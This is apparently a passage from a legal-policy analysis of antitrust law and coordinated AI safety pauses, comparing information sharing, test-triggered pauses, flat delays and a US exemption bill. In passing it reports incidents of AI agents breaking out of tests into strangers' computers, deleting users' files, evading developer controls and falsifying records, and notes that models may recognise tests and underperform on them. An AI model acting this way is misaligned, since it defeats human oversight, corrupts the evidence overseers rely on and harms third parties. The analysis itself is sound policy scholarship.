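In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal hears many competition cases in panels of three, chaired by a lawyer and often including an economist. It is guided more by fairness than by technical rules of evidence. *Royal Mail v DAF Trucks* (2023) shows how it can deal with experts who disagree. The buyers' economist estimated that a cartel had raised truck prices considerably, while DAF's economist found almost no effect. The tribunal, whose members included the economist Derek Ridyard, found neither fully convincing and settled on a 5% increase.

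A panel like that could check a break-even calculation or notice that a model's estimate of the agreement's benefits includes improvements that would have happened anyway. But an economist has no special knowledge of how AI agents behave, and choosing a midpoint is much harder when one estimate is a thousand times the other. The midpoint between 0.01% and 10% is about 5% if one averages the figures and about 0.3% if one averages their orders of magnitude.

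### How nuclear regulators question experts

Nuclear regulators have long needed probabilities for events that have never happened at a given site, and they have developed formal methods for collecting experts' estimates, known as expert elicitation. They did so partly because of a disagreement in the 1980s, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry each sponsored a study of earthquake risks at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Both studies consulted experts, but their answers for some plants were very different. In 1997 a committee led by Robert Budnitz concluded that the disagreement came more from the studies' procedures than from the seismology.

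The committee recommended separating the people who argue for a theory from those who evaluate all the theories. The evaluators have to consider the same data, question the advocates at workshops, and write down the reasons for each judgement. Independent reviewers watch the whole process. The participants don't have to agree, and the aim is a range of probabilities that reflects what the informed technical community could defend.

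A study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste, used similar methods in the mid-1990s. Ten experts estimated the yearly chance that rising magma would cut through the site. They had maps and dates for the small volcanoes nearby, the youngest of which erupted about 80,000 years ago. The average of their estimates was about 1 in 67 million a year, with a 90% range from roughly 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million. The rules allowed the planners to ignore any event less likely than 1 in 100 million a year, so the average was just high enough to keep volcanoes in the safety analysis.

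Some elicitations also test the experts. In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know. If they judge their own uncertainty well, their estimates get more weight.

A similar study of AI could avoid several objections a court would raise to the 2023 survey. The organisers could define the catastrophe and ask for the probability of each step towards it, both with and without a slowdown. They could publish the reasons for the estimates, and an evaluator who took part could defend the result under cross-examination as a personal opinion. The study would carry most weight if a public body commissioned it before any lawsuit.

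Careful questioning of experts would not supply the missing data. The Yucca Mountain experts disagreed about how to interpret a record of past eruptions, and AI experts have no comparable record of disasters. A judge might decide that the questioning had only produced better-documented guesses, especially about extinction. The method has a better chance with the earlier steps, such as whether agents could take over a given number of computers, because experts can be tested on questions like that and the answers may arrive within a year.

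## Would the evidence justify a coordinated slowdown?

Experts may be unable to say how likely human extinction is and still know enough to defend a modest agreement. Suppose the four companies in *Buist v. Anthropic* are choosing among three:

- Sharing: each company sends the others the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, and a report whenever its agents get out of control. Nobody promises to delay anything.
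- A triggered pause: when a model fails an agreed test, its developer stops work on it, and the other companies stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.
- A flat delay: for six months no company trains or releases a model more capable than its current best, whatever the tests show.

The companies can defend any of these on safety grounds only if four claims hold: the danger is real, the agreement reduces it, developers outside the agreement do not undo the reduction, and no less restrictive alternative would work. In the EU and Britain, the companies would have to prove all four. In an American court, the subscribers would have to prove that a less restrictive alternative exists, and the companies would have to support the other three claims.

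### Would an American judge hear the evidence?

In the United States, evidence of catastrophic AI risk matters only if the judge declines to apply the per se rule and agrees that safety counts as a benefit.

Sharing safety information would probably fall outside the per se rule. Felstead thought in 2025 that testing one another's models and exchanging incident reports were unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, and companies that notify the antitrust agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it would not protect a pause.

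The legal risk of a triggered pause depends largely on who runs it. A contract among the companies is the riskiest version. Felstead thinks the companies have at least an arguable case for the rule of reason if each signs separately with the same independent auditor and the tests leave the auditor no discretion. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests another route, in which a professional body like the American Medical Association forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to a profession's rules. To qualify, a rule would have to come from such a body, correct a market failure such as customers' inability to judge quality, and not directly affect price or output. AI engineers would first need such a body, and a pause would fail the last condition because it directly affects output.

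A flat delay, such as an agreement among rivals to release nothing better for six months, would almost certainly fall under the per se rule because it plainly limits output. A judge who hesitated to apply that rule might still use what American courts call a quick look, in which the harm is obvious enough that the plaintiff need not prove it in detail and the companies must immediately justify the agreement.

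It is doubtful that safety counts for any of the three agreements, as Felstead argues from *Professional Engineers*. The companies' best answer is that a safer model is a better product. That argument fits sharing well and a triggered pause fairly well, but it is weaker for a flat delay, which gives customers no new product for six months.

At a generous guess, a triggered pause run by an auditor might have a one-in-three chance of avoiding the per se rule. If it did, there might be a one-in-four chance that the judge would take safety into account. On those figures, the companies would get to argue about the danger in about one case in twelve. In the EU and Britain, they could always try to make that argument, even for a flat delay.

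### Sharing test results and incident reports

To defend sharing, the companies would need to prove that agents sometimes break out of tests and into other people's computers, which the investigations by METR and Anthropic already establish. They would not need to prove that AI could kill everyone.

Sharing could also help. Mistakes in setting up hacking exercises contributed to both companies' incidents, and a rival that heard about them early could check its own exercises before the next run. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have done so because they feared regulators.

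The argument is weakest on whether the reports would change what anyone does. Nobody has counted the incidents that sharing reports prevents, and reading a rival's report makes a company no safer if it carries on as before.

Outsiders are hardly a problem, because sharing safety information does not slow the members down. Milder alternatives exist, but sharing restricts competition so little that they could not be much milder. The companies could publish their reports or send them to a government. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report on them. Most of the large American developers also exchange some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

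The companies could still face antitrust claims over what they share and with whom. If a report mentions a release date or a pricing plan, rivals learn how hard they need to compete, and Felstead points out that even access to an unreleased model may reveal this information. Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, raised similar concerns about Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up in 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in a single day. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems. Singh warned that the exchange of information could itself break the law, and that a court might treat the exclusion of smaller rivals as a boycott.

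The companies could reduce both risks by letting any developer join and by having an outside body remove commercial details from the reports. They could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue over a plan. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment. The department can still change its mind after issuing a letter, and subscribers can still sue.

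### A pause triggered by a failed test

This agreement follows the proposal in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In Felstead's account of the full scheme, the developer of the failed model also holds back related research, and work resumes only when the precautions meet predefined safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to comply: public pressure, a contract among the developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a law. The companies in this example choose the shared auditor, which gives them their best chance in court short of a law.

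A failed test is better evidence of danger than a survey, because it concerns a particular ability in a particular model. But tests can give false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and Singh notes that the feared large-scale harms did not follow its release. Tests can also miss a fault, as Anthropic's did before the Mythos 5 incident. The companies would have to show how often the chosen test is wrong in each direction and define failure in advance. OpenAI's charter is too vague to copy. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter doesn't define such a project, and the one trigger it mentions, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, only "might" apply.

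A triggered pause could also produce evidence that it works, because the auditor can retest the model after the repair. If a pause led to a drop in harmful actions like the one Anthropic measured between Mythos 5 and its newer models, the companies could show a judge a definite improvement in one fault. The judge could not tell from this how much less likely a catastrophe had become, but few other safety measures provide as much evidence.

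Developers outside the agreement could still release a model with the same dangerous ability, in which case the pause would only have changed who released it first. This problem is smaller than it would be under a flat delay, because the pause covers fewer models and ends when they are safe.

The weakest part of the companies' case is the claim that no milder measure would work. Stopping the model that failed is easy to defend, but it is much harder to explain why three other companies must stop work on models that have not failed any test. The auditor could test those models within days and stop only the ones that also fail. The companies might answer that similar models probably share the fault, that tests miss things, and that a developer who has to stop while its rivals carry on will press for easier tests. The last answer is the strongest, but having the auditor choose and run the tests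 removes much of that problem.

The subscribers could also point out that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public without a promise from OpenAI to do the same. This weakens the argument that no developer can risk acting alone, though one company withholding one model does not prove that every company would.

An American plaintiff would have to prove that testing every similar model works virtually as well as stopping them all, which may be difficult. Under Article 101(3), the companies would have to prove that testing does not work virtually as well. They would do better to rewrite the agreement so that a failure stops similar models only until the auditor has tested them.

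### A flat delay

To defend a flat delay, the companies would need the general evidence of danger from surveys, forecasts and the incidents of 2026. A judge could well find on that evidence that AI poses some serious risk. But none of it shows why the delay should last six months rather than two months or two years, and the engineers and the AMA lost because their restraints had no clear connection to the danger they cited.

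The delay has to cover training as well as release, because Amodei's main worry is systems that help build their successors inside the companies. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is training a model, though they can see a release. And a delay makes nobody safer unless researchers use the time well. The companies could spend the six months buying chips and planning their next models, then make up most of the lost progress soon afterwards.

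A coordinated slowdown is most vulnerable to developers outside the agreement. According to Felstead, METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the best models after six months would manage tasks nearly three times as long. An outsider that was five months behind the four companies when they stopped, and that kept up its pace, would be a month ahead of them when a six-month delay ended. It would also have made no commitments to anyone.

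Anthropic itself warned in a June 2026 essay that a slowdown that lets the least careful developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The four companies in the lawsuit are all American. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, reported for Reuters that within a week of Amodei's essay, the French developer Mistral and others rejected his call and accused American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. Competitors have their own reasons to object, but the four companies could hardly tell a judge that these developers will slow down too.

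The companies would have a good answer if told that each should slow down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of them could in theory do so at any time. But in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, and no developer stopped. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic also conceded that pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

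A triggered pause is harder to dismiss as an alternative, because it stops dangerous models and leaves the rest on the market. The companies could argue that waiting for a failed test is too risky because models may recognise tests and underperform on them. That argument is serious, and the incidents of 2026 support it, but it also casts doubt on the tests the companies would need to decide when to end the delay.

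The other obvious alternative is to ask for regulation, as *Professional Engineers* and *Hilti* both suggest. A law that delayed every model by six months would harm customers as much as an agreement to do the same, so it is not really less restrictive. But legislators would make the decision, and companies that had not joined an agreement would also have to obey, at least within the country. Companies would also not be conspiring with their rivals by obeying a binding law.

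In the United States, the companies could say that they have sought the government's help. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging". Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) reported in September that Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown even as pressure for regulation grew. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while they sought exemptions to agree on limits themselves. A company that expects legislation to take years could honestly want both, although an exemption would only allow companies to agree on limits and would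 not require them to do so.

In the EU, the companies could hardly say that no public body was willing to act. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already written much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. Four days after Amodei's essay, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Earlier that month, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had argued for safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). An opponent would quote that as a sign that the two companies preferred to write the rules themselves.

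### Does competition lower the risk?

The case for a slowdown assumes that racing makes AI more dangerous. But on 17 September 2026 Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In a speech in New York the same day, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable", according to an extract published by the European Commission.

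Competition could plausibly lower the risk in several ways. If hospitals and banks use models from many developers, a fault in one model does less damage. Customers can leave a developer whose agents delete their files. A company with no serious rivals has more power that it could misuse and less reason to listen to critics.

On the other side, people who have worked for the developers describe competition pushing safety aside. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan in an interview that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airliner crashes. Developers have less to gain from avoiding failures if customers forgive them.

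Competition probably lowers the risks that customers can see and bear themselves. It does much less to reduce the risk of a swarm of agents attacking strangers, because the victims are not the ones choosing between Claude and ChatGPT. Ribera's claim is therefore stronger for ordinary faults than for the catastrophes a slowdown is supposed to prevent. The danger of relying on one dominant developer is an exception, because a failure there could hurt everybody.

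Ribera supported regulation as well as competition. Three days earlier, she had warned about the concentration of economic power and called for European regulation to identify problems with AI quickly, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). A company could agree with her about regulation and still think that rivals should slow down until it is in place.

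Her view resembles the presumption that Stevens read into the Sherman Act, which the companies would have little chance of rebutting in an American court. In the EU, it is a factual claim that the companies could answer with evidence, but they would have to persuade an authority whose competition chief already believes that reducing competition may increase the danger.

### Weighing $50 billion against extinction

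Suppose a slowdown costs consumers $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put that risk at 0.38%, so the slowdown would reduce it by 0.038 percentage points. Dividing the cost by that reduction shows that the slowdown would break even if extinction were valued as a loss of about $132 trillion. The AI experts put the risk at 3%, which gives a reduction of 0.3 points and a break-even loss of about $17 trillion.

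The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at about $13 million. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to roughly $4,400 trillion, which is about 33 times the break-even loss on the superforecasters' estimate and 265 times the break-even loss on the experts'. The slowdown is worth its cost if an American life is valued at more than about $390,000 on the superforecasters' estimate or $49,000 on the experts'.

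The $13 million is based on small risks to individual workers, and nobody knows whether people would put the same value on a risk that everyone dies together. The total is also more than a century of American output, so nobody could pay it. A court only has to value a small change in the risk, which is more reasonable. A reduction of 0.038 percentage points is worth about $4,900 to each American, compared with a cost of about $150. A reduction of 0.3 points is worth $39,000 each, which many people could not afford, so this method is less reliable with the experts' estimate than with the superforecasters'.

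It also gives a death in 2090 the same weight as a death next year. If the deaths were 40 years away on average and the court discounted them by 3% a year, the loss would fall to about $1,350 trillion. The slowdown would still pass easily on either estimate. If the court counted only subscribers, the slowdown would pass on the superforecasters' figure as long as there were more than about 10 million subscribers. On the other hand, the method gives no value to foreigners or to future generations.

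The calculation so far assumes that the slowdown removes a tenth of the risk. The next table varies that fraction and shows the undiscounted expected benefit to Americans, for comparison with the $50 billion cost.

| Effect of the slowdown on the risk | Benefit if the risk is 0.38% | Benefit if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth | $1,680 billion | $13,260 billion |
| Removes a hundredth | $168 billion | $1,326 billion |
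| Removes a thousandth | $17 billion | $133 billion |
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Adds a hundredth | −$168 billion | −$1,326 billion |

The two estimates lead to different verdicts in only one row of the table. A slowdown that removes more than about 0.3% of the risk passes under both estimates, and one that removes less than about 0.04%, or increases it, fails under both. Under an expected-harm rule, deciding whether the superforecasters or the experts are right may therefore not change the result, and a judge's time would be better spent on whether the slowdown works.

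The rule also seems too permissive. On either estimate, a 4% chance that the slowdown cuts the risk by a tenth would be enough to satisfy it, if the slowdown otherwise had no effect. By the same reasoning, a court could approve almost any agreement among AI developers to do less of anything. But an equal chance that the slowdown raises the risk by a tenth, for example by putting a careless developer outside the agreement in the lead, would cancel the benefit. The companies would therefore need evidence that the slowdown is more likely to help than to hurt, and they have little such evidence for a flat delay.

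If the companies had to prove that the probability of the catastrophe itself exceeds a threshold, they would lose on either estimate, even Hubinger's figure of over 10%. If they have to prove only that the slowdown reduces the risk, the estimates again matter less than the evidence that it does.

### The likely result

| Agreement | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
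| Sharing | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if limited to safety | Probably lawful if limited to safety |
| Triggered pause | Probably unlawful, though a shared auditor helps | Uncertain; better if only models that fail have to stop | Uncertain; the companies would need data from earlier pauses |
| Flat delay | Almost certainly unlawful | Very probably unlawful | Very probably unlawful |

In the United States, sharing would probably survive because it does little harm. The subscribers would have to prove an anticompetitive effect, and most plaintiffs fail at that step, so a judge might never consider whether the reports made anyone safer. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That seems right for sharing. According to Law360, a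 senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

A court would probably strike down an unconditional agreement to delay AI development without hearing testimony about AI. The companies would face triple damages, and the Department of Justice could prosecute the agreement as a crime. An agreement to pause only when a test result triggers it would have to overcome both the per se rule and *Professional Engineers*, and good evidence about the test would not help with either.

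The EU is the most promising place to defend a triggered pause. The companies could offer the failed test as evidence of the danger and the repeated test as evidence of the benefit, and under *GlaxoSmithKline* they need only show that the advantage is sufficiently likely. The pause would fail the indispensability condition if it also covered models that had passed the test. The companies would also have to show that enough competition remained, which is easier when only a few models are off the market. If the Commission did not regard the pause as anticompetitive by object, the companies could try to rely on older cases that let professional and sporting bodies pursue a public-interest aim without meeting the four conditions, though those cases did not involve a handful of rivals.

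To justify a flat delay under Article 101(3), the companies would have to prove that developers outside the agreement would not catch up and that a triggered pause would not be enough. Von der Leyen's support would not protect them, because EU law generally excuses firms when legislation leaves them no choice, but not when officials encourage them.

British courts would ask much the same questions but insist on empirical evidence. This would make a first pause harder to defend than a later one, because the records of earlier pauses would show how often the test raised a false alarm, how long repairs took and whether the models behaved better afterwards. British courts also do not have to follow *European Superleague*, so the companies could try to rely on the public-interest cases even if their agreement had an anticompetitive object. A judge would probably be reluctant to extend those cases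 to a flat delay, because the four companies do not regulate their industry and would save money by competing less.

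## Could the rules of proof be changed?

Companies that want to pause together could collect better evidence or ask for easier rules. In the United States the rules matter more, because good evidence alone would not overcome the per se rule and *Professional Engineers*. Suggested changes range from an official statement of what rivals may discuss to an act of Congress that exempts agreements to delay AI models. They differ in what the companies would still have to prove and in who would judge the danger if a court did not.

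### Guidance from the agencies

From 2000 until December 2024, American companies could consult official guidelines on how the Justice Department and the FTC judge joint projects among rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into whether companies need new guidance and what it should contain. They set a 24 April deadline for comments, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026).

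Several organisations asked for guidance on AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote specifically to request it, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks also asked. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University argued that companies working alone do too little research because a company that makes a basic discovery cannot keep all the gains for itself. Joint work can correct this, it argued, if it happens before a product reaches the market and does not needlessly restrain competition afterwards. This argument supports joint testing but offers little support for a pause, which holds back the finished product.

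ICLE told the agencies that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by stopping companies from starting projects. This is plausible, but nobody can count projects that never started, so the best evidence is what people in the industry say. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. They had not discussed how to counter it, though all would gain from stopping it. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart.

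Guidance would tell companies when the two federal agencies are unlikely to sue, but it would not lift any burden of proof in court. Officials would judge in general terms which kinds of cooperation are safe, and Felstead would like them to say when a pause could come under the rule of reason. But subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, and the agencies cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*.

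Something similar happened with cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies still had enough doubts that Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by 4 August 2026, and it is unclear whether they have since. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the law on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

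Many antitrust experts nevertheless prefer guidance. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether rivals that slow down for safety need special protection, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven answers. Four respondents oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance, two want neither, and one would accept either. One of the two who want neither would prefer regulation, arguing that the major developers have shown that their incentives don't lead them to avoid the risks.

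The most detailed answer came from a panellist who thought that *Professional Engineers* may forbid weighing safety against competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do it anyway. This panellist preferred guidance partly because officials can easily amend or withdraw it. That helps if the guidance is bad, but it makes guidance less dependable for a company planning several years of joint work, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed. The answer also suggests that guidance could do little for a pause. It could reassure companies that want to share test results, which is probably lawful already, but it could not require courts to weigh safety against competition.

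### Advance review of one plan

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, about their own plan. The department's rules require them to disclose everything relevant, including their documents, before they begin the plan. Officials can then investigate independently. The companies do not have to prove the benefit on the balance of probabilities, but they have to convince officials who may know little about AI.

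The FTC's rules are less suitable because the agency ordinarily declines to advise when it could form an opinion only after extensive investigation or testing, and a claim that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe would need both. A plan to share safety reports is easier to review, because officials can see from the agreement what information the companies will exchange. In 2000 the Justice Department cleared a plan of this kind by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, whose members wanted to share information about cyber threats.

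A favourable letter would be most useful to the companies as protection against criminal prosecution. It would not protect them from private plaintiffs, who could make them prove everything from the beginning. The department can still change its mind, but its rules state that it has never brought criminal charges over a plan it had cleared after full disclosure.

Reviews often take months, but a triggered pause would have to begin within days of a failed test. The companies would therefore need to request a review of the whole scheme in advance, including the tests, the auditor and the rules for resuming work. The request would create a useful record even if the agencies never issued a letter, since a judge would be more likely to trust a trigger set before any model failed than one explained afterwards. One of the Chamber's panellists wanted the agencies to reply promptly, and another thought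 a review letter would suit the problem but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well.

### The exemption bill

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason, but it does not change the burdens of proof. Companies also need a formal agreement before they can notify the authorities, and researchers who have just found a dangerous fault may not have one.

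The bill that Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 would go much further. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about certain AI risks and could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models. It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
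- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or switch off an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The companies would have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of these risks. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. Before a delay begins, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

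| Question | Rule of reason, if the judge counts safety | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Companies must support the claim | Companies must identify a risk on the list |
| Does the agreement reduce it? | Companies must support the claim | Companies need not prove it; the Attorney General can stop an agreement likely to increase the risk |
| Would a milder measure work? | Plaintiff must prove it | No separate test |
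| Why did the companies agree? | Relevant, but good motives are not enough | Companies must prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose |

The bill therefore largely replaces proof of effect with proof of purpose. The American Medical Association lost in *Wilk* even though it proved that its concern was genuine. Under a law like this one, a defendant would mostly need to prove that its concern was sincere, and Amodei's essays would help Anthropic much more than they do now, if the court admitted them as evidence.

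The contested estimates would also matter less, because the bill defines a covered risk as the "potential" for AI to do one of the listed things and sets no minimum probability. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents evaded their developer's controls and falsified some records, might be enough to show a potential loss of control. Self-improvement, which worries Amodei most, counts as a covered risk only if there is a "substantial risk" of one of the other harms, so experts could still dispute how large that risk is.

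Even a flat six-month delay, which courts would now almost certainly condemn, could qualify if the notice tied it to a specific risk. Just Security gives a more modest example. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days but fear losing ground if their rivals did not, and the bill would let them agree on the longer period.

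Proving an exclusive purpose could be difficult. A company that races less also spends less on chips and staff, and the subscribers would search its emails for signs that anyone welcomed the savings. A company with mixed motives might lose even if its agreement made everyone safer, while a sincere company could win with an agreement that did nothing for safety.

The main protection against a harmful agreement is the Attorney General's power to ask a court to stop one that is "reasonably likely" to increase the covered risks overall. Suppose a delay has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.5, because a careless outsider takes the lead. The delay would probably lower the risk, but on average it would raise the risk by 0.08 points. The bill does not make clear whether a court should stop such a delay. Private plaintiffs could not use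 this provision, so they would depend on the Attorney General to raise their best argument against a flat delay.

The bill would not help the four companies in *Buist v. Anthropic* with any agreement they made in September, because they would have had to notify the department first. It is also far from becoming law. Schiff and Banks had filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill ten days earlier, and the Senate left it available for a later vote (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). The amendment protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreement itself. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the legislation still contains any exemption.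 If Congress does not pass the separate bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would an exemption protect the public or the companies?

The request for an exemption has met a hostile reception. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson argued that regulations can be barriers to entry that protect incumbents. The administration made the same accusation in its "moat-digging" remark in October, which Law360 reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call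 the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The accusation is stronger against regulation than against a voluntary pause. If only the four leading companies have to stop, smaller rivals face no new barrier to entry and can catch up. But Ferguson was objecting to the combination of regulation and a pause. If a licensing law held back newcomers while an exemption let the leaders agree to spend less on racing each other, the leaders would benefit from both. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring any safety agreement to be open to every developer on the same terms. The bill covers companies of any size, but it does not require large companies to let small ones join their agreements.

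The bill also keeps the notice of a delay secret. The Justice Department could not release it under freedom-of-information law, so customers might never learn that an agreement had delayed their models. Some secrecy is sensible, since a notice might describe a way to build a weapon. But Congress could amend the bill to let the department publish at least the names of the companies and the length of the delay.

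The developers do not all want the same thing. Amodei asked for an exemption in September. Google endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill in July, but its executive quoted in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) praised the bill's rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, and did not mention delays. OpenAI thinks the companies need no exemption to begin. It is probably right about sharing safety information, but for a pause, the companies would be relying on a court to make an exception that the Supreme Court has refused to make since 1978.

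### A presumption after a failed test

Congress could choose something between guidance and a full exemption. For example, it could require courts to presume, whenever an independent evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a model, that the danger is real and that a short pause on that model reduces it. The subscribers could try to rebut that presumption.

The statute would have to specify the presumption's effect, because under Federal Rule of Evidence 301 a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. The subscribers would have to offer some evidence against the pause, but the burden of persuasion would stay with the party that originally had it. Congress would also have to exempt such pauses from the per se rule and let safety count as a benefit, or no judge would apply the presumption.

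A failed test may also be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, and the test catches 90% of them but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Then 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones fail, so only 32% of the failures are real. The presumption would treat a danger as proved when it is probably absent. If every failed model takes a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first, about 50 models fail both, and about 81% of those are dangerous. A legislature could therefore require two different tests, or require the evaluator to publish its error rates. (Two tests with the same blind spot would add much less.)

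The pause could still be worthwhile at 32% if the danger were great enough and the pause short. In that case, it would be more honest for Congress to lower the standard of proof than to have judges presume something that is probably false. Britain considered a lower standard for proving harm from some mergers, and a legislature could set one for proving a safety benefit. It should then apply the same lower standard to evidence that the pause makes things worse.

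The presumption should not extend to similar models that have passed the test or not yet taken it, because the evaluator has found nothing wrong with them. The presumption should also depend on who pays the evaluator. An evaluator that relies on the leading developers for income might be reluctant to fail their models, or too willing to fail a newcomer's.

The EU already has something like a presumption for ordinary agreements. Its block exemptions make categories of agreement lawful, so firms whose agreement fits one need not prove that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The block exemption for research and development does not protect agreements that limit output, so a pause would need a new exemption. The Commission could withdraw the protection in a particular case, but it would have to show why.

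### An expert who works for the judge

American judges can already appoint their own experts under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. Both sides may question the expert, and the burden of proof stays the same. In 2002 Judge Posner recommended appointing one in a price-fixing case about corn syrup, so that the judge and jury would not have to depend entirely on the parties' opposing economists.

The best-known example is the silicone breast implant litigation, in which Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence that implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not establish a link. Although they could draw on studies of thousands of women, they took more than two years. An AI panel that took as long would be assessing the danger of models no longer in use.

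A judge would also struggle to find neutral experts. Many people who know how AI agents escape control have worked for a developer or depend on developers for access to models. Even so, a small panel could answer limited questions within a few months, such as whether a repair requires the other companies to stop too. It could also question the parties' experts, as nuclear regulators do, and report where those experts agree. But its estimate of the chance of extinction might be no more reliable than anyone else's.

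### Exemptions that expire

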